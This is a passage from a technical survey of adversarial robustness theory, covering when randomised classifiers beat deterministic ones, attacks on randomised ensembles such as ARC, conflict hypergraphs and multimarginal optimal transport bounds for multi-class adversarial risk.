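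The threshold theorem leads to a better classifier, one that answers $+1$ only where both linear classifiers do. It is safe at all four points, so its adversarial risk is 0. Its $+1$ region is a wedge, which no linear classifier can produce.

The gap can be as large as 1. Suppose all the data sits at one point in the plane, and each classifier in the class is wrong on a half-plane that touches the ball around this point at a single place. Every classifier then has an adversarial risk of 1. But if the defender draws the direction of the half-plane uniformly at random, any one destination fools the drawn classifier with probability zero, so the mixture has a risk of 0. A constant classifier that gives the correct label also has a risk of 0. The gap is always zero if the $+1$ regions are nested. For a point with label $-1$, moving into the smallest region the attacker can reach also means moving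 into all the larger ones, so one attack fools every vulnerable classifier.

For two classifiers with $+1$ regions $A$ and $B$, the gap has a simple link to the existence proof for two classes, which used the inequality

$$R_\varepsilon(A\cup B)+R_\varepsilon(A\cap B)\le R_\varepsilon(A)+R_\varepsilon(B).$$

A fair coin toss between the classifiers has two cuts, their union and their intersection, so its risk is half the left side. The average risk of the two classifiers is half the right side, so the expected matching penny gap is half the difference between the two sides. If $A$ and $B$ are both optimal in a class that also contains their union and intersection, the left side cannot be smaller than the right, and the expected gap is zero.

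Larger mixtures work the same way. Each group of members whose probabilities add up to more than $\alpha$ has a region where all of them answer $+1$, and the union of these regions is the $+1$ region of $f_\alpha$. If a class is closed under unions and intersections, it contains every $f_\alpha$, so no mixture of finitely many members can have a lower risk than the lowest the class can achieve or approach. Two poor members may still have a positive gap, but it is never large enough to bring the mixture's risk below that level. Linear classifiers in the plane are not closed under unions and intersections, but the class of all measurable classifiers is, which is why Pydi and Jog found no need to randomise.

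### A price on each attack

Pinot and colleagues allowed a very large class of classifiers and still found that mixing helps, because their attacker pays for moving a point. The threshold argument fails in that case. Suppose that a mixture errs with probability $a$ at some data point, that an attack can raise this to $b$, and that every move costs the attacker $\lambda$. The attacker's best net payoff is

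$$\max(a,\ b-\lambda).$$

Now cut the mixture at a random threshold. A share $a$ of the resulting classifiers err without any attack, which is worth 1 to the attacker, and a further share $b-a$ err only after a move, which is worth $1-\lambda$. The average payoff is

$$a+(b-a)(1-\lambda)=b-\lambda(b-a).$$

Without a penalty, both expressions equal $b$, as the threshold theorem requires. With a penalty, the mixture does strictly better whenever $b-a$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the attacker then incurs the full penalty for a move that adds an error only some of the time.

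Randomising can beat every deterministic classifier when the attacker incurs a penalty for each move. In the example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, let the penalty be $\lambda=0.6$. Against the coin toss between them, a move raises the chance of an error by at most 1/2, which is less than the penalty, so the attacker leaves the data alone and gets 1/4. The best deterministic classifier answers $+1$ only outside the interval from $-1/2$ to $1/2$, and the attacker can fool it at every point for a net payoff of $1-0.6=0.4$ each. Whether randomising helps with two classes thus depends partly on whether each attack carries a penalty or the budget is the only limit.

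### Mixtures of trained networks

Pinot and colleagues tested their trained mixtures with PGD along the gradient of the mixture's average loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) prove in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this attack can fail even against linear classifiers. Each step is the same as a PGD step against one auxiliary classifier, which combines the members' weights and may not be in the mixture.

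For example, suppose that two equally likely classifiers give the correct label scores of $0.9-\delta_1$ and $0.9-\delta_2$, where $\delta$ is the change to the input and its Euclidean length is at most 1. Setting $\delta_1 = 1$ and $\delta_2 = 0$ makes the first classifier's score negative, so the mixture errs half the time. A diagonal change lowers both scores by only 0.71 and fools neither classifier. But the average cross-entropy is 0.60 for the diagonal change and 0.54 for the first one, so an attack that maximises average cross-entropy misses the change that causes errors. With two classes, maximising cross-entropy against a single network finds a change that fools it whenever one exists, but this can fail for a mixture.

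Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the mixture's classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each classifier, it estimates the shortest path across its decision boundary, changes the input in that direction, and keeps the change unless it makes the mixture more accurate. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained mixtures using the method of Pinot and colleagues and attacked them on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

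| Architecture | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Mixture of two, PGD | Mixture of two, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 44.6 |
| VGG-16 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 42.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |

Under ARC, the mixture's apparent gain of 9 to 15 points became a loss of 3 to 6. The same happened on three other datasets, including ImageNet, and ten random restarts did not make PGD stronger. The table compares a single network under PGD with a mixture under ARC, which slightly favors the single network. But when Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC throughout and varied the mixing probability, always choosing the first network gave the best result.

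They also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method meant to give networks different weaknesses. Each network withstood about 87% of the attacks made for the others. An equal mixture of the three had 43.4% accuracy under PGD but only 14.9% under ARC. Attacks that fail to transfer are therefore weak evidence of a matching penny gap. An image has a gap only if no single change within the budget fools all the members that are vulnerable on that image, and an attack made for one network is not designed to find a change that fools them all.

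In Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, the same authors work out why these mixtures did so badly. Let two classifiers have adversarial risks $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, and let $p$ be the share of the data on which the attacker can fool either one but not both at once. If the defender uses the first with probability $q$, the risk of the mixture is

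$$q\,\eta_1+(1-q)\,\eta_2-p\,\min(q,\,1-q).$$

The error is linear in $q$ on each side of $q=1/2$, so it is lowest at 0, 1/2 or 1. Choosing each of the two classifiers with probability 1/2 gives a lower error than using either alone exactly when $p>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$. Otherwise, using the better classifier alone is optimal. With three classifiers, it is enough to check ten candidates: each classifier alone, each pair with equal probabilities, all three with equal probabilities, and the three assignments of the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

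In the mixtures of Pinot and colleagues, an attacker can fool the second network on practically every image. With $\eta_2=1$, mixing helps only if $p$ exceeds $1-\eta_1$. If the true accuracy under attack of the ResNet-20 in the table is 45.7%, then $\eta_1$ is 54.3% and $p$ would have to exceed 45.7%. Mixing would therefore help only if, on at least 84% of the images where the attacker can fool the first network, no single change could fool both. The search under PGD also gave about 0.9 as the best probability of using the first network. By the formula, 0.9 can never be the only optimum, which hinted that the attack was missing something.

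Dbouk and Shanbhag also prove a limit for larger mixtures. If the members' risks in increasing order are $\eta_1\le\dots\le\eta_M$, no choice of probabilities can bring the risk of the mixture below the smallest of the numbers

$$\eta_1,\ \frac{\eta_2}{2},\ \dots,\ \frac{\eta_M}{M}.$$

No better bound is possible from the individual risks alone. The bound suggests that every member should be nearly as robust as the best one. The paper's training method, BARRE, aims for this by attacking the current mixture, including the newest network, and training that network on the resulting adversarial examples. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC, again with a budget of 8/255.

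| Architecture | One network | Mixture of independently trained networks | BARRE mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 5 members | 42.0 | 45.8 | 47.4 |
| MobileNetV1, 5 members | 46.2 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| ResNet-18, 4 members | 48.7 | 51.4 | 52.1 |

Here the mixtures are more robust than one network, at least against the best attack available for them. Most of the improvement comes from mixing networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and BARRE adds another 0.3 to 1.6 points. The results are still far from the theoretical limit. If all four ResNet-18 members had the first one's risk of 51.3%, the lowest possible risk would be a quarter of that, which corresponds to an accuracy of 87%.

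Dbouk and Shanbhag also compared BARRE with MRBoost, which trains several networks and averages their scores without randomising. With four networks each, the two methods came within 0.1 points of each other under attack on all three architectures, while MRBoost was 0.6 to 1.5 points more accurate on clean images. But MRBoost ran all four networks on every image and BARRE only one. In this experiment, then, the advantage of randomising over a deterministic combination was lower cost per image, not higher accuracy. (The defender still has to train and store all four.)

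### Attackers who can try again

Adversarial risk measures the probability of an error on a single attempt. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who can submit the same input many times and needs only one success. If a randomised classifier is right with probability $c$ independently on each attempt, it is right on all $N$ attempts with probability $c^N$. With $c=0.9$ and ten attempts, that is about 35%. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so repeating an input does not help the attacker. In the example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, a persistent attacker eventually fools the coin toss on every data point, so the risk of the coin toss rises from 3/4 to 1, while the risk of the constant answer stays at 1/2.

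Lucas and colleagues measured the effect for randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, using 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. They compared the usual version, which draws new noise for every prediction, with one that always reuses the same noise. As the number of attempts grew, the usual version became less accurate than the fixed-noise version, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 copies.

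Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against an attacker who gets only one attempt, by running PGD against random and fixed versions of three defences. Fixing the noise made almost no difference for randomised smoothing with at least five noisy copies, or for a defence that cleans up the input with an energy-based model. The third defence adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. With three patterns, it matched the original. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic part, but the 21-point loss with one pattern is large. It is hard to know how much of that loss is real, since random noise also makes gradients less reliable and may have caused PGD to miss successful attacks on the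 original. Fixing the noise also invalidates the mathematical guarantee of randomised smoothing, which requires fresh noise.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues reply that their theory concerns expected accuracy, the average performance over many inputs, rather than the chance of withstanding repeated attempts. Both measures are legitimate, and which one matters depends on the application. A spam filter that lets through one copy in ten of a mass mailing still blocks most of the spam, but the same rate is a failure for a malware scanner if the attacker can keep uploading the file.

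### Fixing the random draws in advance

A defender worried about repeated attempts can make all the random draws once, before release, and take a majority vote over them. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, bound how much robustness this can cost. Their theorem assumes that the attacker has a finite number $K$ of possible changes to each input. Let $r$ be the adversarial risk of the randomised classifier, and choose a margin $\gamma<1/2$ and a small $\beta$. If the defender draws

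$$t=\frac{100}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{K}{\beta}$$

versions of the classifier, then with probability at least $1-\beta$ the majority vote has an adversarial risk of at most

$$\frac{2r}{1-2\gamma}+\beta .$$

The proof separates two kinds of data points. At some points, an attack can make the randomised classifier err with probability at least $\frac12-\gamma$. These points are at most a fraction $2r/(1-2\gamma)$ of the data, because otherwise the average error would exceed $r$. At all other points, the correct answer has an expected vote share above $\frac12+\gamma$ under each of the $K$ changes. With $t$ draws, the probability that the majority vote is wrong for a particular change is small enough that the sum over all $K$ changes is also small.

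For example, with $r=0.1$, $\gamma=0.05$ and $\beta=0.01$, the vote has a risk of at most about 23%. The theorem is weaker than the threshold result for two classes, which does not increase the risk, but it applies to any number of classes and the defender does not have to find the right threshold. The bound is uninformative for mixtures with a high risk, such as the coin toss between $f_1$ and $f_2$, where doubling 3/4 gives a value above 1. The number of draws is also impractical for images. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, so the formula gives about 350 million draws.

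Ahmadi and colleagues started from a network whose first layer contains random filters that change with every prediction. They trained only 11 networks on CIFAR-10, each with its own fixed random filters, and compared their majority vote with a vote over 30 fresh draws of the original network. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, the fixed version classified 63.0% of images correctly and the random version 62.5%. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 67.0% and 65.9%. These small leads do not show that fixing the filters helps, because the fixed version also had the benefit of 11 separately trained networks. Both versions did better under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is normally stronger. This suggests that the attacks were poorly suited to majority votes and that better-suited attacks would lower both accuracies.

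## Games with more than two classes

Three data points are enough to show how a third class changes the game. Suppose they have equal weight and different labels, and sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1. The attacker may move each point by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.55. The attacker can move any two points to the same location, since the midpoint of a side is 0.5 from both ends, but cannot do this with all three, because even the centre of the triangle is $1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$ from each corner.

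A deterministic classifier that is safe from attack at one corner must give that corner's label throughout the ball around it. The ball contains the midpoints of two sides, so the attacker can fool the classifier at both other corners. The lowest adversarial risk without randomising is therefore 2/3. Randomising reduces the adversarial risk to 1/2. No location lies in more than two of the balls, so where two balls meet, the classifier can choose between their two labels with equal probability. It is then right with probability at least 1/2 wherever the attacker moves a point.

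No classifier can guarantee an error rate below 1/2, because the attacker can send each point to the midpoints of its two sides with equal probability, which makes two labels equally common at every midpoint. This attack and the coin-tossing classifier form an equilibrium. If the defender cannot randomise, the min-max is 2/3 and the duality gap is 1/6.

The gap exists only while pairs of balls meet and the triple does not:

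| Budget | Points that can meet | Lowest deterministic risk | Lowest randomised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| From 0.5 to just under 0.577 | any two | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Larger | all three | 2/3 | 2/3 |

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) and *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) contain independently found three-class examples of this kind.

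### The conflict hypergraph

The conflict graph only records which pairs of points the attacker can bring together, so it is the same for budgets of 0.55 and 0.6. Dai and colleagues therefore use a conflict hypergraph. A hypergraph is like a graph, except that its edges, called hyperedges, can join any number of vertices. Here the vertices are the data points, and a set of points is a hyperedge if their labels all differ and their balls all have a location in common. A hyperedge therefore contains at most one point from each class. Each point on its own is a hyperedge, and so is every non-empty subset of a hyperedge.

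Let $p_v$ be the weight of data point $v$, and let $q_v$ be the lowest probability that a randomised classifier gives to the correct label anywhere in the ball around $v$. The adversarial risk is then 1 minus the sum of all $p_vq_v$, and the lowest possible risk follows from a linear program:

$$1-\min_f R_\varepsilon(f)=\max_q\ \sum_v p_vq_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_v\ge0,\quad \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

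Every classifier satisfies the constraints because the balls around the points in a hyperedge share some location, and the probabilities the classifier assigns to those points' labels at that location cannot add up to more than 1.

Conversely, some classifier achieves any $q$ that satisfies the constraints. At a location $x'$, let the probability of label $y$ be the largest $q_v$ among the points with label $y$ whose balls contain $x'$, or zero if there are none. The points that attain these maxima have different labels and their balls all contain $x'$, so they form a hyperedge and the values sum to at most 1. Any leftover probability can go to any label. The resulting classifier is right at $v$ with probability at least $q_v$ under every attack.

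The dual program describes the attacker. It assigns an amount $z_e\ge0$ to every hyperedge and minimises the total, subject to

$$\sum_{e\ni v}z_e\ge p_v\quad\text{for every point } v.$$

For each hyperedge $e$, the attacker picks a location that all its points can reach and moves at most $z_e$ of each point's mass there. The defender can be right about only one label at that location, and therefore about at most $z_e$ of the mass there, so no classifier can be right on more than $\sum_e z_e$ of the mass. By linear programming duality, the attacker's and defender's optima are equal, so every finite dataset has an equilibrium in which both players may randomise.

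With unequal weights in the triangle and a budget of 0.55, the lowest risk is 1 minus the larger of 1/2 and the largest weight. Randomising therefore helps exactly when every weight is below 1/2. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, randomising lowers the risk from 0.6 to 0.5. The attacker then assigns 0.2 to each pair that includes the heaviest point and 0.1 to the remaining pair.

With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, always answering with the heaviest class is optimal and has a risk of 0.4. An optimal attack can assign 0.3 to each pair that includes the heaviest point, which gives each light point a total of 0.3, more than its weight of 0.2. By complementary slackness, $q_v$ is zero at both light points in every optimal solution, so no optimal classifier protects either of them.

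### Why two classes need no fractions

A deterministic classifier has $q_v=0$ or $q_v=1$ at every point. Choosing the points with $q_v=1$ to maximise their total weight is a set packing problem, and allowing fractional values of $q_v$ gives fractional set packing. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair of problems to study when randomising helps. Set packing is NP-hard in general, so the best deterministic risk can be harder to compute than the best randomised one.

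Hyperedges with more than two points place no further constraint on a deterministic classifier. If it violated the constraint for such a hyperedge, at least two of the hyperedge's points would have $q_v=1$, and those two would already conflict as a pair. The deterministic risk in the triangle therefore stays at 2/3 when all three balls share a common point.

With two classes, the threshold theorem for mixtures makes fractional values unnecessary in the linear program. Rounding a solution at a threshold $\alpha$ sets $q_v$ to 1 for points labeled $+1$ with $q_v>\alpha$ and points labeled $-1$ with $q_v\ge1-\alpha$, and to 0 for all others. If two points with opposite labels are both rounded to 1, their original values sum to more than 1, so they cannot conflict. Some threshold gives a solution at least as good as the original.

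The argument works because the rules for the two labels are opposites. A third label would need a rule opposite to both, and no such rule exists. In the triangle, rounding the three values of 1/2 assigns a 1 either to two conflicting points or to at most one point.

### A ring in the max-norm

Attacks on images usually limit the change to each pixel, so the balls are boxes. The triangle example fails under this distance, called the max-norm, because boxes that overlap in pairs all share a point. If two boxes overlap, their intervals overlap along every axis. On each axis, intervals that overlap in pairs all share a point, because the largest left end is no greater than the smallest right end. Combining these points across the axes gives a point that lies in every box.

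A ring of five points still works. Suppose that they have equal weight and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.5, so that two differently labelled points conflict if neither coordinate differs by more than 1:

| Point | Position | Label | In conflict with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 1 | B, E |
| B | (0.9, 0.2) | 2 | A, C |
| C | (1.3, 1.1) | 1 | B, D |
| D | (0.4, 1.9) | 2 | C, E |
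| E | (−0.5, 0.95) | 3 | D, A |

A deterministic classifier can be safe at two points that are not neighbours, such as A and C, but any third point would be a neighbour of one of them, so its risk is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can set every $q_v$ to 1/2, since no three boxes share a location, which gives a risk of 1/2. The attacker can prevent any lower risk by sending each point to its two meeting places with equal probability.

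With only two classes, the labels would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible for an odd number of points. Longer odd rings have smaller gaps. For $n$ equally weighted points, the gap is $1/(2n)$, which is 1/10 for five points and 1/14 for seven.

### Three structures that leave room for randomising

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomising can help on a finite dataset only if the conflicts contain at least one of three structures:

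- a group of points that all conflict in pairs, called a clique, whose balls do not all share a location;
- an odd hole, which is a ring of five or more points, odd in number, where only neighbours conflict;
- an odd anti-hole, which is the reverse of an odd hole, so that each point conflicts with every other point in the ring except its two neighbours.

The proof adds a constraint to the linear program for every clique, whether or not its balls share a location. The new constraints do not affect deterministic classifiers, because these can be safe at no more than one point of a clique. They can lower the best randomised score only if some clique is not already a hyperedge. With these constraints, a theorem about perfect graphs guarantees a whole-number solution for all weights exactly when the conflict graph has no odd hole and no odd anti-hole. The advantage of randomising is the sum of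 two parts, one from cliques that are not hyperedges and one from odd holes and anti-holes.

None of these structures can occur with two classes. In the max-norm every clique is a hyperedge, so only odd holes and anti-holes matter. A five-point anti-hole is also a five-point hole, so the smallest new case is the seven-point anti-hole. If every clique in it is a hyperedge and the weights are equal, the lowest deterministic risk is 5/7 and the lowest randomised risk is 2/3, a gap of 1/21. Any three of the seven points include two that conflict, so each label can appear at most twice and this case needs at least four classes.

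If a set of labelled points contains one of the structures, some choice of weights gives a positive gap, but other weights may not. In the triangle, the gap is zero if any single weight is 1/2 or more. An algorithm can check for the structures in polynomial time. Deciding whether the gap for given weights is at least a given size is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conjecture that no exact test for a positive gap can run in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

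### How much randomising can gain

The triangle is the smallest member of a family in which the gap grows with the number of classes. Suppose each of $K$ classes has a single point, one unit along its own axis in $K$-dimensional space. Any two points are $\sqrt2$ apart, so the adversary can move them to the same place once its Euclidean budget reaches $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$, but it needs a budget of about 0.816 to do this with three points. Between these budgets, a deterministic classifier can be right on only one point, while a randomised one can be right half the time on every point. The gap in risk is therefore $\frac12-\frac1K$. With ten classes, randomising lowers the risk from 90% to 50%.

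No finite dataset can have a gap above 1/2. In an optimal solution, points with $q_v$ above 1/2 cannot conflict with one another, so a deterministic classifier can be right on all of them. On every other point, the randomised classifier is right at most half the time, so it gains at most 1/2 over the deterministic one.

The family has only one point in each class and does not work in the max-norm. To build a less special case, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use a 1993 construction by Fan Chung, Richard Cleve and Paul Dagum. It starts from a graph without triangles, joins six copies of it without creating any triangles, and repeats the process on the resulting graph. The largest set of points without conflicts grows at most fourfold each time, so its share of all points falls by at least a third. Starting from the ring of five points, four steps give 6,480 points, and a deterministic classifier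 can classify at most 512 of them correctly, about 8%. A randomised classifier can still be right half the time, because no three points all conflict with one another.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that any such graph is the conflict graph of some dataset in a high enough dimension, including under the max-norm. The number of classes grows no faster than $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ for $n$ points, so most classes can have many members. They know of no similar construction based on anti-holes. All these datasets are artificial, with very many pairwise conflicts and no triple overlaps, and the gap on real data may be far smaller.

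### Stacking the classes

Continuous distributions have infinitely many points, so García Trillos and colleagues replace the linear program with optimal transport. Let $P_i$ be the part of the data with label $i$, and $Q_i$ the same mass after an attack. A defender who knows the attack answers with the label that has the most mass at each location. The mass that the defender gets right is the total mass of the smallest measure $\lambda$ that is at least as large as every $Q_i$ everywhere. The attacker therefore solves

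$$\min_{\lambda,\,Q_1,\dots,Q_K}\ \lambda(\mathcal X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_i\le\lambda,\quad W_\infty(P_i,Q_i)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every label } i,$$

where $\lambda(\mathcal X)$ is the total mass of $\lambda$. The max-min of the game is 1 minus this minimum.

The attacker moves mass from different classes to the same points to make the total mass of $\lambda$ as small as possible. In the triangle with a budget of 0.55, $\lambda$ has mass 1/3 at each corner before the attack. The optimal attack puts mass 1/6 from each of two classes at each midpoint, which reduces $\lambda$ to mass 1/6 at each midpoint and 1/2 in total. With two equally common classes, the minimum of $\lambda(\mathcal X)$ is $\frac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$, where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the smallest total variation distance the attacker can create between them. The max-min is then $\frac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$, as in the transport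 formula for two classes.

García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalised barycentre problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycentre is a kind of average of several distributions. It is the distribution they can all reach with the least total transport. In the generalised version, the classes may differ in size, and each needs to match only part of $\lambda$.

### Transport with many marginals

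Ordinary optimal transport pairs points from two distributions. Multimarginal optimal transport forms larger groups, with one point from each of several distributions. For every non-empty set $A$ of labels, let $\pi_A$ describe how much mass the attacker puts into groups with exactly those labels. García Trillos and colleagues show that the barycentre problem is equivalent to

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_A\int\big(1+c_A\big)\,d\pi_A,$$

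provided that the groups use up the mass of every class exactly. The cost $c_A$ is the least total cost of bringing the points of a group to one location. For an attacker with a budget, it is 0 if their balls share a location and infinite otherwise. The 1 counts each group once, however many members it has, because the defender can be right about only one of them. For finite data this is the dual linear program again, with groups in place of hyperedges.

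The attacker can sometimes force more errors with smaller groups. In one example with six equally weighted points, three inner points have different labels and can all meet. Each can also meet its own outer point, which can meet no other point. If the attacker groups the three inner points, the outer points stay alone, making four groups. The defender gets one point right in each group, or 4/6 of the data, so the forced error is 1/3. Pairing each inner point with its outer point makes only three groups and raises the forced error to 1/2.

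García Trillos and colleagues also rewrite the problem so that every group has $K$ places, one for each class, which is the format standard software uses. They fill the empty places in smaller groups with an extra "ghost" element. They warn that such general-purpose methods can become too slow with more than four classes.

### Recovering an optimal classifier

The dual of the transport problem gives the defender's strategy. It assigns a number $g_i(x)$ to every data point $x$ with label $i$ and maximises the average of these numbers over the data, subject to

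$$\sum_{i\in A}g_i(x_i)\le1+c_A\quad\text{for every group.}$$

With a budget, $g_i(x)$ plays the role of $q_v$, the guaranteed probability of a correct answer. An optimal classifier gives label $i$ at a location $x'$ at least the probability

$$f_i(x')=\max\Big\{0,\ \sup_x\big[g_i(x)-c(x,x')\big]\Big\},$$

where $x$ ranges over the data with label $i$ and $c(x,x')$ is the attacker's cost for the move. With a budget, this is the highest guarantee among the points of class $i$ that can reach $x'$, as in the construction for finite data. Any leftover probability can go to an arbitrary label.

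García Trillos and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for randomised classifiers if closed balls in the input space are compact, and that solutions of the transport problem and its dual give an equilibrium. One step of the proof applies Sion's theorem to a game in which one player chooses measures and the other chooses dual potentials, as in Kantorovich duality, and the payoff is linear in each player's choice.

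The formula always gives a measurable classifier when the data are finite, but with continuous data the supremum may run over uncountably many points, and with a fixed budget the result may not be measurable. The proof with unions and intersections avoided such problems for two classes, but it relied on a classifier being a single region. García Trillos and García Trillos report that García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim proved in a separate paper that an optimal classifier exists for any number of classes. The classifier may have to randomise, as in the triangle.

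The transport form also covers attackers who pay for each move, and it shows why randomising can then help even with two classes. Without a price, the right-hand side of every constraint is 1, and two-class problems have whole-number solutions. With a price, the right-hand side can be a fraction. In the earlier example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, the point at 0 conflicts with the points at $-1$ and $+1$. If each move costs 0.6, the constraints are

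$$g(0)+g(\pm1)\le1.6,\qquad g\le1.$$

Setting all three values to 0.8 is optimal. The corresponding classifier gives the correct label probability 0.8 at each of the three positions. Leaving a point alone then gives the attacker a payoff of 0.2, and moving it onto a point of the other class gives $0.8-0.6=0.2$. The attacker's best total payoff is therefore 0.2, compared with 0.25 against the coin toss between $f_1$ and $f_2$ and 0.4 against the best deterministic classifier.

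### Leaving out the larger conflicts

If class $i$ has $n_i$ points, there are almost $\prod_i(1+n_i)$ possible hyperedges. That is about a billion for three classes of 1,000 points each, and about $10^{37}$ for the CIFAR-10 training set, which has ten classes of 5,000 images. In most of these sets the points have no common location, but an algorithm still has to find the sets in which they do.

For a Euclidean budget, Dai and colleagues test whether the smallest ball that contains all the points in a set has a radius of at most $\varepsilon$. If the centre of the sphere through the points lies within their convex hull, this radius satisfies

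$$r^2=\frac{1}{2\,\mathbf 1^\top D^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

where $D$ is the matrix of squared distances between the points and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Otherwise, fewer of the points determine the ball. For the triangle with side 1, the formula gives $r^2=1/3$. It needs only the distances, so images with thousands of pixels cause no extra difficulty once these are known.

A simple way to save computation time is to ignore all hyperedges with more than $m$ points. This removes constraints from the defender's program, so the maximum accuracy can only rise and the resulting bound on the risk can only fall. For the attacker, it rules out some attacks without adding any. The result is therefore still a valid lower bound on the risk of every classifier, although it may be too low. In the triangle with a budget of 0.6, ignoring the triple gives a bound of 1/2 instead of the true 2/3.

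Dai and colleagues interpret the weaker bound as the exact value of another game, in which the attacker must give the defender a list of $m$ labels that includes the correct one. With $m=1$, the defender knows the correct label. With $m=2$, an attacker who moves a point to the centre of the triangle must let the defender rule out one of the three labels, so the defender can be right half the time. The bound rises as $m$ grows, and it is exact for the original game when $m$ equals the number of classes.

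An even cheaper bound solves a separate two-class problem for every pair of classes and then combines the results. If $a_{ij}$ is the lowest risk for classes $i$ and $j$ alone, the bound is

$$\max_s\ \sum_{i,j}\Pr(\text{label}=i)\,a_{ij}\,s_{ij},$$

where $s$ is a symmetric matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows each sum to 1. In the corresponding game, the attacker must choose a pair of labels before seeing the individual input. For the ring of five points, the pairwise risks are 1/2 for labels 1 and 2 and 1/3 for each of the other pairs. The combined bound is 2/5, compared with a true value of 1/2.

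To judge how loose a lower bound is, Dai and colleagues also compute an upper bound from a generalisation of the Caro–Wei theorem. The method draws data points at random, repeatedly, and keeps a point if it comes up before all the points that conflict with it. No two kept points can conflict, so some deterministic classifier is safe at all of them. In the ring of five, each point conflicts with two neighbours and is kept with probability 1/3. Some classifier therefore has a risk of at most 2/3, which is not far above the true deterministic minimum of 3/5. Drawing some points more often than others can tighten the bound. If the upper and lower bounds nearly agree, neither larger hyperedges nor randomising can make much difference.

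*Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (2024) applies another method, column generation, to the same linear program. This method works with a small selection of variables, here the attacker's groups, and adds new ones as it goes. As before, stopping early is safe because an exact solution for a limited selection of groups is still an attack that the attacker could carry out.

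### Cross-entropy and other losses

Until October 2025, these methods for several classes covered only the error rate. In that month García Trillos and García Trillos extended them to other losses, including cross-entropy. For an attacker with a budget, the constraints stay the same and only the objective changes:

$$\min_q\ \sum_v p_v\,(-\log q_v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

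This problem is convex, and with two classes it gives the earlier bound from the conflict graph. In the triangle with equal weights, the lowest cross-entropy is $\log2\approx0.69$ when only pairs of points can meet and $\log3\approx1.10$ when all three can. Because $-\log q\ge1-q$, the error rate also gives a lower bound on cross-entropy, but it is only 0.50 and 0.67 in these two cases. Most networks are trained with cross-entropy, so the direct bound is a better benchmark for their training loss.

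The choice of loss also changes which classifier is best. García Trillos and García Trillos study a family of losses

$$\ell_\alpha(q)=\frac{1-q^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

which gives the error probability $1-q$ for $\alpha=0$ and approaches cross-entropy as $\alpha$ tends to 1. Suppose that the points of the triangle have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the budget is 0.55. The best guaranteed probabilities of a correct answer are:

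| Loss | Heavy point | Each light point |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$ (error rate) | 1 | 0 |
| $\alpha=1/2$ | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| $\alpha\to1$ (cross-entropy) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| $\alpha=2$ | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Minimising the error rate sacrifices accuracy on low-weight points, while a larger $\alpha$ spreads accuracy more evenly across points. With finite data, finding the classifier is an $\alpha$-fair packing problem, for which optimisation researchers already have algorithms.

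On the attacker's side, cross-entropy softens the rule that $\lambda$ must be at least as large as every class. The barycentre problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda,\,Q_1,\dots,Q_K}\ \lambda(\mathcal X)+\sum_i\int\log\frac{dQ_i}{d\lambda}\,dQ_i,$$

with the same budget constraint on each $Q_i$, and the lowest cross-entropy is 1 minus this minimum. For a given attack, the best $\lambda$ is the sum of the classes instead of their upper outline. Substituting this sum leaves the average uncertainty, or entropy, of the label for someone who sees the attacked input. An attacker who wants to raise cross-entropy therefore makes the labels as uncertain as possible, as in the two-class theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed.

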